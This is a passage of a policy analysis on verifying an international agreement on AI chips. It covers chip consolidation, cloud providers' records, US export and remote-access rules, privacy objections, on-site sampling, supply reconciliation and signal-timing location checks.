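Existing restrictions on moving chips apply mainly at borders. For example, Mayer Brown's *Administration Policies on Advanced AI Chips Codified, with Reverberations Across AI Ecosystem* (2026) describes an American rule of January 2026 that sets the terms on which companies can get licenses to export certain advanced chips to China. The rule does not stop a company from moving chips from Texas to Ohio. MIRI's requirement of advance notice would cover that move, but not a rental such as that of Colossus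 1 to Anthropic. A rental would leave the register of chips unchanged, so inspectors would have to learn of the new user by monitoring how the chips are used.

Market concentration also doesn't create a right to inspect. *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (2026) describes on-site inspection as an established way to check exported chips and suggests that the same methods could later serve an international agreement. But an owner that admits its customers' auditors has no duty to admit inspectors from a rival state, however few data centers it runs. MIRI's draft makes access mandatory and suggests that inspectors should be able to reach any covered cluster within 12 hours from an airport with scheduled international flights.

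Keeping AI chips apart from other computers would make it easier to check what the chips are doing. START I, the 1991 treaty on strategic nuclear weapons, similarly barred long-range missiles from space-launch sites so that inspectors wouldn't have to tell the two kinds of rocket apart. Data center companies commonly put AI chips and ordinary servers in the same building, so market concentration does not separate them. This lack of separation matters less than the lack of access, because MIRI regards separation as helpful but not strictly necessary and accepts that it might be more trouble than inspecting mixed sites.

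The last function, switching chips off, already exists in one sense. Koopmanschap and Barten point out that an operator can cut the power to all the chips in a facility from a single point, and this applies to commercial data centers as well as those under a treaty. But another state lacks a way to order the shutdown and to be sure that the chips stay off. MIRI's proposal would require chips to be off whenever inspectors could not rule out a banned use, and someone would have to keep checking that they were.

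If a state persisted in a violation, others could disable or destroy its chips as a last resort. Scher and colleagues give this as one reason for consolidation, because chips in known places are easier to watch and attack, and a state that expects an attack has less reason to cheat. Large commercial sites are already exposed to such monitoring and attack.

Plan A, a 2026 proposal from the AI Futures Project, looks for less violent methods. According to Astral Codex Ten's *AI Chip Regulation Is Not A Dystopian Surveillance State*, the plan's chip rules would eventually include software that lets either the United States or China halt the chips in registered data centers. No commercial owner has a reason to give a foreign power such a switch. 80,000 Hours' *AI 2027's author returns with a plan to change the ending* describes another option, which is to build new data centers in third countries,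 where a rival could destroy them with less risk of starting a war.

### Where the extra work would fall

The second premise is closest to correct about physically gathering the chips. MIRI's proposal would leave the largest sites in place, so the companies that built them have already gathered the chips there. For these sites, an agreement would mainly add duties to declare the chips, report transfers, admit inspectors and accept limits on use. Negotiating these duties could be hard, but it would involve few parties.

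Smaller holdings would require much more physical work. Suppose 1 percent of a world stock of 50 million H100e is in clusters averaging 100 H100e. Those 5,000 clusters would hold 500,000 H100e, about as much as Stargate Abilene had in March 2026. Inspectors could deal with Abilene at one site, but the small clusters would require 5,000 searches and, under MIRI's rule, 5,000 removals.

Nobody has measured how AI chips are actually distributed across facilities. Scher and colleagues expect that a relatively small number of facilities house the vast majority of chips, so states could secure most of the world's compute early. They assume that cluster sizes follow a Pareto distribution, in which a few clusters are enormous and most are small, and fit that distribution to data on AI supercomputers. The fit could be wrong for small clusters, which are harder to observe. *Verifying Restrictions on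 Frontier AI Research* (2026) also expects monitors to know about the large clusters under an agreement, and identifies small, secret data centers as the danger.

MIRI regards consolidation as a response to the limits of current chips. If chips could reliably report their location and use, or if inspectors could control them remotely, gathering them might be unnecessary. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the best such mechanisms would take two to five years to develop, plus more time to install. Someone would still have to find the old chips before retrofitting them.

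### Whether concentration would last

An agreement that relied on market concentration would need the market to stay concentrated for as long as the agreement lasted. The best reason to expect this is the cost of competing at the frontier. Belfield estimated that a training run of $2 \times 10^{29}$ operations, which might be possible by 2030, would take tens of millions of H100e, 5 gigawatts of power and hundreds of billions of dollars. Few organizations could raise that much money or secure that much electricity in one place. Companies that already have large grid connections also have a good reason to install new chips at those sites.

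Regulation might strengthen this tendency, because some monitoring costs don't depend on a site's size. If cameras, guards and inspections cost $10 million a year at every site (an invented figure), the annual cost would be $100 per chip at a site with 100,000 H100s and $10,000 per chip, about a third of the chip's price, at a site with 1,000. Small operators would have a strong incentive to sell their chips or rent space in a larger facility. Governments could add to the pressure by making access to new chips depend on compliance, as Belfield proposes.

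An agreement would change the incentives that produced the concentration. If monitoring applied only to companies with more than a million H100e, a company with 1.2 million could avoid it by transferring 300,000 to an affiliate. MIRI's draft forbids states to break up or reassign clusters to avoid the rules, but an agreement that relied on the existing market would have no such ban. A government that fears an attack might also scatter its chips, because concentrated chips are more exposed. Scher and colleagues count this exposure as an advantage of consolidation.

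Chip ownership could become less concentrated without anyone moving a chip, because new chips quickly outnumber old ones. Suppose the world stock doubles each year and the five hyperscalers buy only half of the new chips. Their share would fall from 71 percent to about 60 percent after one year and 55 percent after two. Hyperscalers currently buy more than half, and an agreement that limited chip production would slow the change. Without such a limit, ownership could become considerably less concentrated before negotiators finished a treaty.

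Sovereign AI policies also spread chips out. CSIS's *The AI Diffusion Framework* lists Malaysia, India, Indonesia, Saudi Arabia, Singapore and the United Arab Emirates among the countries whose AI ambitions depended on getting more compute. Such policies can add locations without adding many owners. According to reports cited in Just Security's *What Comes Next After Trump's AI Deals in the Gulf*, the United States would allow 500,000 chips a year into the UAE, of which the Emirati company G42 would receive 100,000 and American companies operating there would get the rest. American companies would therefore own 80 percent of these chips, but inspectors would still need Emirati permission to see them.

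American policy on where chips may go has been unstable. According to a Fudan University analysis of a draft American rule, foreign projects buying more than 1,000 chips would probably have needed prior approval and would have had to disclose sensitive details, such as the data center's purpose. That would have given Washington a partial register of clusters abroad. Reuters' *US Withdraws Plan to Further Burden Close Allies Wanting AI Chips* (2026) reported that the Commerce Department withdrew its planned rule on global chip exports in March 2026. MIRI argues that an agreement can work without worldwide membership as long as its members control advanced chips, the factories that make them and access to cloud computing. Such control would limit the damage from chips spreading to non-members, but only if members used it.

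Competition law is a further threat to concentrated ownership. Authorities can block mergers between cloud companies, and courts can break up a dominant company. A treaty that depended on five owners would give governments a security reason to protect market power that their own competition authorities are supposed to limit. However, a break-up would not necessarily disrupt inspections. If a court separated Amazon's cloud business from its retail business, the data centers would change owners but stay in the same places.

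Large sites will probably outlast the concentration of ownership in a few companies. Economies of scale in power and networking favor large sites whoever owns them, while a court ruling or a new financing arrangement can quickly change the owner. But whether sites stay large also depends on how developers train models. Belfield concedes that the case for relying on a few companies would be much weaker if larger training runs stopped producing better models, if algorithms became much more efficient, or if developers could train well on chips in many separate places.

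### Would reliance on a few firms entrench them?

An agreement that relied on a few companies as points of control could make those companies harder to challenge. Governments would be reluctant to impose penalties that might drive out a company whose records they needed, and the company could use that reluctance to bargain for lighter rules. New competitors would have to meet inspection requirements designed around the incumbents. Belfield thinks frontier AI projects led by Big Tech would have less legitimacy than a partnership between companies and allied governments.

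Defenders of chip regulation answer that rules for large companies are ordinary. *Astral Codex Ten* compares Plan A's rules with American controls on addictive medicines, under which factories and pharmacies register with the government and accept inspections. It argues that chip regulation should be easier, because there are fewer factories and their owners are bigger. The comparison is a good answer to the fear that checks on chips would mean surveillance of ordinary people, but it does little to answer the objection about entrenchment, since chips are easier to regulate because so few companies are involved.

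Plan A would combine monitored data centers with more competition. It would let several companies in several countries reach similar capabilities and require developers to publish the research behind their models. According to *Astral Codex Ten*, the plan's designers expect about ten companies in three to six countries to have at least a quarter of the leading laboratory's compute by 2035. Mandated consolidation makes this combination possible because many owners can keep chips in the same monitored building. An agreement that relied on market concentration would become harder to verify as the number of owners grew, so it would give governments a reason to resist new competitors.

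Consolidation could still entrench whoever runs the facilities. Under MIRI's rule, a university with 200 H100s would have to move them to a larger facility, and hyperscalers would often have the most suitable space. Governments could require these hosts to accept outside owners on fair terms, or pay for neutral facilities, but they might do neither. *Astral Codex Ten* raises a similar concern about Plan A: a less idealistic government could adopt the parts that concentrate power, such as a ban on training new models with freely downloadable weights, and leave out the duty to publish research, which is meant to spread power.

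## What a government can learn from its own cloud companies

The third premise is that governments can count AI chips through the companies that own them. A government's main obstacle with its own companies is legal, because the companies already keep most of the necessary records. The seven American firms that owned about 78 percent of the AI compute sold by the end of 2025 would all have to comply with a valid US order. The US government came closest to ordering a count in 2023 and has since focused on exports.

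### Records that companies already keep

A company that pays $34,000 for a chip has commercial reasons to keep track of it. Its suppliers send invoices, its accountants need an asset register to calculate depreciation, its utility meters the electricity, and its billing staff need usage logs. Nobody designed these records for verification, and each covers only part of the information an agreement would require.

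| Record | Number of chips | Place | Use |
|---|---|---|---|
| Purchase invoices | Type and quantity bought | First delivery address | Nothing |
| Asset register | Chips still on the books, if the entries are detailed enough | Usually the site | Nothing |
| Electricity bills | A rough estimate of chips running, if the type is known | The site | Whether the load is heavy or light |
| Customer identity records | Nothing | The customer's address, not the chips' | Who is renting |
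| Chip-hours billed | Chips rented out | Usually the data center or region | The most computing a customer could have done |

Invoices are useful mainly because the seller has a copy. If a cloud company declared 400,000 chips while Nvidia and the server assemblers had records of shipping it 450,000, officials would know to ask about the other 50,000. But an invoice does not show whether the buyer later resold the chips, scrapped them or shipped them abroad.

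An asset register should include those later changes, but accountants care more about value than about serial numbers, and one entry may cover all the equipment in a building. Leased chips could also be counted twice. Microsoft rents some capacity from neoclouds, so Microsoft and the neocloud could both report the same chips unless the government asked for serial numbers or specified whether companies should report the chips they own or the chips they operate.

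An electricity bill is harder for the company to falsify because the utility issues it. With the usual overheads, a steady draw of 200 megawatts is consistent with about 100,000 chips of 1,000 watts each. A company that had declared 60,000 chips would have to explain the other 80 megawatts, which might be powering ordinary servers on the same supply. The bill is little help in detecting idle chips and no help in detecting chips still in a warehouse.

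Billing records are the best evidence of use. A customer that rents $N$ chips for $T$ seconds, each with a peak speed of $p$ operations a second, can perform at most

$$C_{\text{max}} = N \times T \times p$$

operations. For 10,000 H100s over 60 days, that is about $10^{26}$, or about $5 \times 10^{25}$ at a more realistic 50 percent utilization. The bill does not show whether the customer trained one large model, trained twenty small ones or ran a finished model for the public.

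Chip-hours that no customer paid for also matter. Suppose a site has 100,000 H100s, or 72 million chip-hours in a 30-day month. If the owner billed customers for 60 million and logged 4 million as repairs, 8 million would be unaccounted for. Running at half speed, the chips could perform almost $3 \times 10^{25}$ operations in those hours, about three times the level at which EU law presumes that a model poses systemic risk. A government checking a limit on training would therefore need records of idle time and the owner's internal use as well as the bills.

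### Four roles for compute providers

Governments that regulate AI mostly depend on what developers report about themselves. *Governing Through the Cloud* (Heim, Fist and colleagues, 2024) argues that cloud companies could check those reports, much as banks check their customers under money-laundering rules. One provider typically serves several developers and can tell from how much computing each uses which few need attention. There are also far fewer providers with enough chips for frontier AI than there are banks. The paper counts companies that use all their chips themselves as "compute providers", so that a developer cannot escape the rules by calling its use internal. It gives providers four roles: securing, record keeping, verifying and enforcing.

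Securing means protecting models and data from theft and attack. Providers already do much of this with guards, access controls and firewalls. Heim and colleagues think these measures are probably enough to stop opportunistic attackers, if customers also protect their own systems, but not skilled, persistent and well-funded ones. A government could set a legal minimum, as American law does for data centers that handle health records or arms-related data. It could enforce it by requiring providers to register, or by making security a condition of a license to buy chips. For an agreement that limits training, the main benefit would be to make trained models harder to steal.

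Record keeping is the easiest role, because providers already collect the data for billing and maintenance. A law would have to specify which records to keep, for how long, and when officials could see them. Heim and colleagues would in many cases leave the records with the provider until the government obtained them through an existing legal power, such as a warrant. For a very large training run, a regulator might require a report even without suspicion. A chip count would also need routine reports, because officials could not add up the national stock from records they saw only after an incident.

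Verifying means checking what customers say. A provider can probably establish who a large customer is, recognize large-scale training and inference, and estimate how many operations the work took. It cannot currently check details such as the training data without seeing the customer's code or data. The law would have to require developers to declare their work and providers to compare those declarations with what the machines did. In one of the paper's examples, a developer says it trained several small models, which would fall under different rules from a single large one, and the provider checks whether the pattern of chip use fits that claim. Providers would also need to report in a standard form, because otherwise a developer could avoid the rules by splitting its work among several of them. Heim and colleagues acknowledge that methods for recognizing types of work still need to become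 robust against customers who try to disguise their work.

Cloud providers can enforce rules by closing a customer's account, which is technically simple because they control the machines. They cannot yet block one particular model without looking at the customer's code or data. A law could forbid providers to supply a large training run that the developer had not reported, as in the UN brief's scheme. Providers could also act under their own terms of service without any new law, but this would sometimes be expensive. SpaceX, for example, would give up as much as $15 billion a year if it cut off Anthropic.

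In these roles, the provider mostly acts as a check on its customers, but a chip count concerns the provider's own property. Oracle has little reason to lie about how many chips OpenAI rents, but it might want to understate its own stock under an agreement that capped chips. Officials would then need records from companies Oracle deals with, such as its chip supplier, landlord and utility.

### American attempts from 2023 to early 2026

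President Biden's Executive Order 14110, of October 30, 2023, contained the closest thing to an American chip register. It directed the Commerce Department to require anyone who acquired, developed or possessed a large computing cluster to report its existence, location and total computing power. The initial threshold was $10^{20}$ operations a second in a single data center, equivalent to 50,000 to 100,000 H100s, depending on the precision of the arithmetic. Few clusters were that big in 2023. By July 2026 the 60-odd largest sites averaged the equivalent of about 200,000 H100s, but most of the world's AI compute was elsewhere, so the same threshold would probably miss much of it.

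Under the order, cloud companies would also have to run an identification program for foreign customers and tell the government when one of them trained a model that could be used for malicious cyber activity. In January 2024, the Bureau of Industry and Security, which administers export controls within the Commerce Department, proposed a rule to carry this out. According to *Compute Monitoring* (Lu 2025), an article in the *Harvard Journal of Law & Technology*, each report would have included the customer's name, address, means of payment, email addresses, telephone numbers and IP addresses.

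A scheme limited to foreign customers would have revealed nothing about OpenAI or Anthropic. Heim and colleagues therefore proposed extending it to American customers who use compute at frontier scale. In 2024, California's legislature passed a bill that would have made operators of large clusters identify such customers of any nationality, but the governor vetoed it.

President Trump revoked Executive Order 14110 on January 20, 2025, his first day back in office. The Bureau of Industry and Security had proposed, but not finished, a rule to collect quarterly reports on large clusters and training runs. The customer-identification proposal also rested on an order from Trump's first term, so the revocation removed only part of its legal basis. Lu still described that proposal as a draft in the fall of 2025. Because a new president can revoke such orders in a day, a lasting agreement would need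 legislation that sets reporting duties.

Days before leaving office, the Biden administration had also issued the AI Diffusion Rule, which would have required licenses for exports of advanced chips to any country, with exceptions for trusted destinations and companies. The rule, which the Bureau of Industry and Security published as *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion*, also added a control on the weights, the internal numbers, of some closed models. Under the bureau's guidance, chips approved under an ordinary license would have counted against a limit for the country receiving them, while a company with special approval would have had its own limit there. The chips' owner would have had to apply for that approval, and the guidance allows for other parties owning the building, providing security and using the computing power.

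These running totals would have given the US government a partial record of where advanced chips were abroad. But amid protests from industry and allied governments, the Trump administration announced in May 2025 that it would not enforce the rule. It considered a new global rule but withdrew it in March 2026.

American rules on exports to China require information about who will use the chips. Under the January 2026 licensing terms (Federal Register, 2026), an exporter must list remote users from China and seven other places, including Russia and Iran. The buyer must screen its own customers to prevent unauthorized remote access, and an independent laboratory must test every shipment to confirm what the chips can do. This information is detailed but covers only shipments that need such a license.

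### The remote-access rule of November 2026

For years, a Chinese company could rent chips abroad that it could not legally import, because the Bureau of Industry and Security had concluded in 2009, and again in 2014, that export controls did not cover computing power provided over a network (Wiley law firm, *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities*, 2026). A new rule, effective November 19, 2026, narrows that exception. In *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026), the bureau says the rule is meant to stop companies from using data centers in third countries to get around existing restrictions.

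The rule requires a license to export or re-export advanced chips, or to transfer them within a foreign country, if the party doing so knows that they will go to a data center that supplies a "significant" amount of computing power to certain companies. These are companies whose headquarters or ultimate parent is in Macau or a country under an American arms embargo, such as China. In export law, "knowledge" includes awareness of a high probability, so a seller cannot escape the requirement by not asking. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) says that data centers and exporters must investigate who directly or indirectly owns or controls their customers.

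"Significant" means more than 12,000,000 units of total processing performance, or TPP. The TPP of a chip is its peak speed in trillions of operations a second multiplied by the number of bits in each operation, at whichever precision gives the highest score. Cleary Trade Watch's *BIS Further Restricts Exports of Artificial Intelligence and Advanced Chips to China* (2025) gives 4,800 as one of the scores at which export controls on advanced chips apply to a single chip. The H100 scores far more:

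$$1{,}979 \text{ trillion operations a second} \times 8 \text{ bits} \approx 15{,}800$$

Dividing the threshold by that score gives the number of chips:

$$\frac{12{,}000{,}000}{15{,}800} \approx 760 \text{ H100s}$$

Nvidia's recent B300 scores about 60,000, because it can perform some 15,000 trillion 4-bit operations a second. About 200 of them, fewer than three racks of 72, would reach the threshold. At half their peak speed, 760 H100s would need about 15 days to perform $10^{24}$ operations, the level at which MIRI's proposed ban begins, and over four years to perform $10^{26}$. The threshold therefore covers data centers much too small for frontier training.

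An operator cannot avoid the rule by dividing its chips among connected buildings. According to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), the threshold also applies across "linked data centers", which share resources, balance workloads and replicate data as a unified whole. Suppose an operator rents a Chinese company 400 H100s at each of two sites. Each site is well below the threshold, but if the two are linked, their total of 800 exceeds it.

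The rule also applies when a data center changes its customers. If a site in Malaysia imports chips for local businesses and later starts renting 1,000 H100s to a Chinese company, its owner or operator must then get a license. Data centers that were already supplying that much before the rule came out have 90 days, until February 17, 2027, to get one if they want to continue. Morrison Foerster calls some of the rule's claims about the legality of past arrangements "contestable", so this part may face a legal challenge.

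A separate provision extends the license requirement for advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, because the bureau sees a high risk of diversion there. Companies with American headquarters or an American ultimate parent do not need this license, as long as whoever exports or transfers the chips reports doing so. The same rule formally rescinds most of the AI Diffusion Rule.

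The US government will learn a useful amount from this. An export license application normally names the goods, their quantity, the recipient and the intended use, so officials should see many of the larger deals in which Chinese companies rent chips abroad, including some that began before the rule. They should also receive reports of new shipments to American-owned sites in the five added countries, and those reports could start a register there.

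But export controls don't give the government a full count of chips. A chip that Nvidia sells to Microsoft for a site in Texas never leaves the country, so it needs no export license and creates no record under the rule. A French company that buys 10,000 chips for French customers doesn't have to apply for a license either. Licenses and export reports record chips as they move, so even in the five added countries the government would need other records to find out which older chips were still there. As of December 2026, none of the American rules described here that are still in force requires a company to report all the chips it holds in the United States.

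The threshold also gives companies a reason to keep some arrangements small. A Chinese company could rent 700 H100s at each of ten unconnected data centers, 7,000 in total, without bringing any site above 12,000,000 TPP. It could not easily combine them into one training cluster, because the connections would probably make the sites "linked", but it could run separate experiments or finished models. Morrison Foerster advises operators with several sites to consider separating the computing power that serves Chinese customers from the rest. This separation might help a government if the pools were large and declared, but it would make those customers' use harder to see if the pools stayed below the threshold.

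One exemption from the license requirement depends on what the chips are used for. It covers commercial recommender systems, which choose the products or posts that a user sees, because the bureau does not regard them as the same kind of threat. A company might use the exemption to hide the training of a language model on the same hardware. To detect this, someone would have to examine the pattern of use, because the customer's identity and the number of chips would be the same in either case.

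### Outside auditors and comparable duties abroad

Audits could fill some of the gaps inside the United States. On September 29, 2026, AI companies and President Trump signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence (the administration's term for AI), a set of voluntary commitments. Reuters reported in December that Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX had agreed to form internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by the end of the year. Minimum standards for internal controls are due by January 31, 2027.

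The six companies include the main seller of AI chips and the two largest independent developers, so auditors with broad access could compare sales with use. But they do not include Microsoft, Amazon and Oracle, which together owned about 6.9 million H100e at the end of 2025, roughly 35 percent of the world's total. The audits might also not cover chip inventories, since an auditor can examine how a company tests and secures its models without counting its hardware.

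Heim and colleagues cite an EU directive that, for environmental reasons, requires data center owners and operators to report energy data if their computing equipment has a capacity of 500 kilowatts or more. The reports include installed power, energy consumption and data traffic. Five hundred kilowatts can supply at most 500 chips of 1,000 watts each, and fewer once the rest of the server is included, so the rule covers quite small AI sites. It also covers data centers without any AI chips, and a power figure alone isn't enough to tell which sites have them. The EU's AI Act is more closely related to how computing is used, but it places the reporting duty on developers, who must notify the European Commission when a model passes $10^{25}$ operations.

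There is less evidence about China. Heim and colleagues list it among the jurisdictions that were trying to impose reporting requirements on AI companies or compute providers in 2024, and Lu writes that it may be considering measures based on compute. The Chinese government could also learn a good deal without a reporting law, because it owns some of the country's largest data center operators.

The thresholds differ widely because the rules have different purposes. For comparison, the AI Diffusion Rule required exporters using one of its exceptions to send the bureau a certification before shipment when the total exceeded 253,000,000 TPP, according to a legal summary on JD Supra.

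| Rule or proposal | Threshold | Approximate H100s | Main duty | Status |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Executive Order 14110 | $10^{20}$ operations a second | 50,000–100,000 | Report the cluster's location and capacity | Revoked in January 2025 |
| AI Diffusion Rule exception | 253,000,000 TPP | 16,000 | Send a certification before export | Never enforced; rescinded in November 2026 |
| Remote-access rule | 12,000,000 TPP | 760 | Obtain a license | In force since November 2026 |
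| EU energy reporting | 500 kilowatts of computing equipment | Under 500 | Report energy data | Reporting began in 2024 |
| MIRI's draft agreement | 16 H100e | 16 | Register the chips and move them if necessary | Proposal |

### Privacy and constitutional objections

Cloud companies promise their customers privacy, and many customers would object if the government made those companies monitor them. Amazon, Microsoft and Google let customers encrypt data with keys that the provider does not hold. They also offer confidential computing, which keeps data inside a protected part of the hardware while the chip processes it, so even the provider's staff cannot read it. A government that wanted to know what was in a training run might have to order the provider to weaken these protections.

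Lu argues that such an order could violate the Fourth and First Amendments to the US Constitution. The Fourth Amendment prohibits unreasonable searches. Courts have often held that it gives less protection to information people hand to a company, but Lu argues that customers who encrypt their data still reasonably expect privacy. A provider that searched customers' data only because the government told it to might count as the government's agent, and the search would then need the same justification as a police search. The First Amendment restricts the government's power to compel speech, and Lu argues that an order to write decryption software would compel speech because code can be a form of expression.

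The 2024 customer-identification proposal shows that a reporting rule can run into these problems even if it doesn't mention encryption. It would have required providers to report training runs for models with capabilities useful in cyberattacks, but it didn't explain how a provider should judge a model's capabilities. A provider might have had to look at the customer's data or model to do so. According to Lu, a rule that instead required providers to report objective measures, such as the processing power a customer used or how long training lasted, would probably be constitutional.

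Supporters of a chip count can therefore answer that they do not need any customer content. The provider already records the number of chips in a building and the hours each customer rented them for billing. Heim and colleagues add that the customers involved would be a few companies, while privacy laws such as the EU's mainly protect individuals. This answer is convincing for the number and location of chips, and it partly covers their use, because billing data give an upper limit on how much training a customer could have done. It does not cover checks on what data went into a model or whether a developer ran a required safety test. Heim and colleagues hope that confidential computing could eventually let customers prove such facts without revealing anything else, but this needs more research.

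The companies also have rights over their own records. In *City of Los Angeles v. Patel* (2015), the Supreme Court struck down a rule that made hotels show their guest registers to the police on demand, because it penalized hotels for refusing without first giving them a chance to have a neutral party review the demand. A chip-reporting law could probably meet this standard by setting regular deadlines and letting companies challenge additional requests. This would cause little delay in a quarterly count, but a company could use a challenge to delay an urgent request for records after a suspected violation.

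## What a rival government could check

An American company's report about its chips can reassure Washington, which can punish the company for lying, but it can't reassure Beijing. The international part of the third premise is that rival governments can count the chips through the companies. This requires evidence that is reliable even if the companies and their home government are jointly deceiving the rival.

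Much of the evidence that a government can use to check its own companies is of little use to a rival government. American officials can compare a cloud company's asset register with Nvidia's invoices because the two companies keep their records separately. Chinese officials could suspect that the American government had coordinated those records, and the electricity bill too, because they all come from companies under American law. *A system overview for near-term, low-trust AI compute verification*, a working draft, describes a monitoring system for rival states that is therefore designed for the worst case, in which a government colludes with all of its domestic companies.

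Hiding 500,000 H100s would be hard to organize. It would mean concealing $17 billion of spending, at $34,000 per chip, from investors, auditors and tax officials, and everyone who helped would have to stay silent. This could reassure a rival government somewhat, but probably not enough for it to accept limits on its own AI.

### Correct and complete declarations

A country's declaration can be correct but incomplete, as nuclear inspectors learned in Iraq. During the 1980s, the International Atomic Energy Agency regularly checked the nuclear material Iraq had declared and found it in order. After the 1991 Gulf War, inspectors discovered a large secret weapons program, partly at a research center they had been visiting. The agency has since offered states an Additional Protocol, under which states provide more information and give inspectors access to places outside the declared sites.

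Concentrated ownership helps far more with checking that declarations are correct than with checking that they are complete. Suppose the five hyperscalers had declared every chip they owned at the end of 2025, and inspectors had confirmed every entry. The inspectors would have accounted for 71 percent of the world stock by dealing with five companies. They would not have learned where the other 5.8 million H100e were, and they could have calculated that number only if they already knew the world total.

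### Counting chips on site

An on-site count needs less new technology than any other check. A state would declare each chip's serial number and location. Inspectors would pick entries at random and check whether the listed chips were in the racks. Labels are easy to copy, so inspectors could also verify each chip's identity electronically, using a secret key stored inside it.

The sample can be surprisingly small. If a fraction $f$ of the entries is false, a random check has a probability of $1-f$ of landing on a true one. The probability that $n$ checks all land on true entries is $(1-f)^n$. Inspectors who want to find at least one false entry with confidence $c$ need to bring that probability down to $1-c$, which gives

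$$n = \frac{\ln(1-c)}{\ln(1-f)}$$

The total number of entries does not appear in the formula, which holds as long as the sample is a small part of the declaration. But a violator needs a certain number of chips, and in a large declaration even a big diversion is a small fraction. For an imaginary declaration of 20 million chips, the numbers are:

| False share of entries | False entries | Checks needed for 95% confidence |
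|---|---|---|
| 1% | 200,000 | about 300 |
| 0.1% | 20,000 | about 3,000 |
| 0.05% | 10,000 | about 6,000 |
| 0.01% | 2,000 | about 30,000 |

Even 6,000 checks would be manageable. At ten minutes each, they would take 1,000 hours, or one working week for 25 inspectors, plus travel. Concentration would save much of the travel. If chips were spread as in Liang's July 2026 count, about 1,600 checks would be at the 60-odd largest sites, an average of 27 per site. The remaining 4,400 would be at smaller sites, often with only one or two at each.

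Inspectors who look for the chips listed in a declaration could discover that a state had moved some of them to a secret site. This check would miss chips that the state never declared, because they have no entry. To find undeclared chips inside declared buildings, inspectors could pick racks on the floor and look up their serial numbers in the declaration. Neither check covers buildings that the state left off the list.

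Honest mistakes would complicate the result. If technicians failed to record the replacement of one chip in a thousand, a declaration of 20 million chips would contain 20,000 wrong entries, and a sample of 3,000 would usually include a few. The parties would have to agree in advance how to tell a clerical error from a diversion, for instance by giving the owner a short deadline to produce the missing chip.

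Rehman (2026), in *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act*, criticizes an American bill for requiring only "periodic" audits, because an owner who knows the date can move incriminating equipment out beforehand. An owner could also move the same chips from one site to the next so that inspectors count them twice. Inspections would therefore need to happen at short notice, with a ban on transfers while they are under way and cameras or seals to show whether the chips are moved afterwards.

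According to an earlier MIRI report, *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024), states could start such inspections immediately. The obstacle is getting permission to enter. Scher and Thiergart argue more generally that greater access can often substitute for technology that does not exist yet.

### Reconciling supply with declarations

To test completeness, inspectors need a figure for how many chips ought to exist. They can calculate one from production. If $M$ is the number of chips made, $R$ the number retired and $D$ the number declared, then

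$$U = M - R - D$$

is the number unaccounted for. Nuclear accountants make the same calculation for uranium and plutonium. It appeals to verifiers because it can reveal hidden chips without anyone having to find the hiding place. Scher and Thiergart recommend tracking chips and their supply chain in preference to searching for secret data centers, partly because so few factories make the chips.

The weakness is that $U$ is a small difference between large numbers. Suppose production and retirement records imply a stock of 20 million H100e, and states declare the same amount. If the calculated stock could be off by 5 percent, as many as a million H100e might still be missing from the declarations. That is more than the estimated 620,000 in SpaceXAI's entire fleet at the end of 2025. At a stock of 50 million, the same percentage error could hide 2.5 million.

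The 5 percent figure is illustrative, but errors of that size could easily arise. Some chips fail testing after they leave the chip factory, others wait in warehouses or with server assemblers, and outsiders may not know when a company scraps old ones. A state could also exaggerate $R$ by reporting that it had destroyed chips it kept. Outside estimates are much too rough for this purpose, because most of Epoch AI's ranges are far wider than 5 percent.

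Counting at the factory would reduce the error for new chips. *Verification methods for international AI agreements* (Wasil, Reed and colleagues, 2024) includes chip factories among the places inspectors would visit, to establish how many chips each one produces. If inspectors recorded every serial number there, they could later account for the chips by matching lists. The uncertainty about older chips would remain, but it would stop growing. As the total stock grew from 20 million to 50 million H100e, a missing million would fall from 5 percent of the stock to 2 percent, although the missing chips would be just as capable.

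Concentration in manufacturing is more useful for verification than concentration in ownership, because TSMC makes most advanced AI chips. But China would have to trust production figures from TSMC in Taiwan and from chip designers in California, and the United States would have to trust Chinese figures for chips made in China. Each government would probably want its own inspectors at the other's factories.

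Governments can also look for undeclared sites without permission. Wasil and colleagues list satellite and infrared images, electricity use, customs data and financial transactions as possible evidence, along with a way to evade each. A state could put a data center underground or next to a power plant, buy through shell companies, or make its own chips so that none cross a border. Each of these methods adds cost and delay, and a violator would have to use several at once.

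### Locating chips by signal delay

Inspectors could track chips remotely if the chips reported their locations. Transformer's *Chip location verification is the new export control battleground* describes a way to do this by timing a signal. A server at a known location contacts the chip, the chip replies with its authenticated identity, and the server measures how long the exchange takes. GPS is unsuitable because its signals are too weak to get through data center walls and are easy to fake.

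No signal travels faster than light, which covers about 300 kilometers in a millisecond. If the reply arrives after $t$ milliseconds, the chip's distance $d$ from the server is at most

$$d \leq \frac{300 \times t}{2} \text{ kilometers}$$

If a chip replies to a server in Singapore within 4 milliseconds, it must be within 600 kilometers of that server, so it can't be in Shenzhen, some 2,600 kilometers away. An operator can delay the reply to make the chip look farther away, but can't make the reply travel faster than light.

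IAPS's *Location Verification for AI Chips* estimates that such a system would cost less than $1 million to set up and run for several years. According to AI Frontiers' *Can "Location Verification" Stop AI Chip Smuggling?*, fewer than 500 servers could locate chips with good accuracy worldwide, and Nvidia would only need to update the software built into its chips. CSET's *Tracking AI Chips* describes timed signals as the most practical method if physical inspectors follow up the leads, but it calls the cost "feasible but non-trivial" and warns that policymakers have paid too little attention to the method's shortcomings.

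Location verification is imprecise. Voltgrid News' *NVIDIA Location Verification for Non-US Neoclouds; Tool Covers 100K GPUs* (2026) reports CSET's estimate that the method is accurate to about 20 miles at best, which is enough to distinguish Malaysia from China but not a declared data center from a secret one across town. Security is a bigger problem between states. An attacker who extracted a chip's secret key could put it in another device in Singapore, which would then answer location checks for a chip in Shenzhen. MIRI's *Summary* of the Scher and Thiergart report says current chips have no protection designed to stop a well-resourced attacker from doing this.

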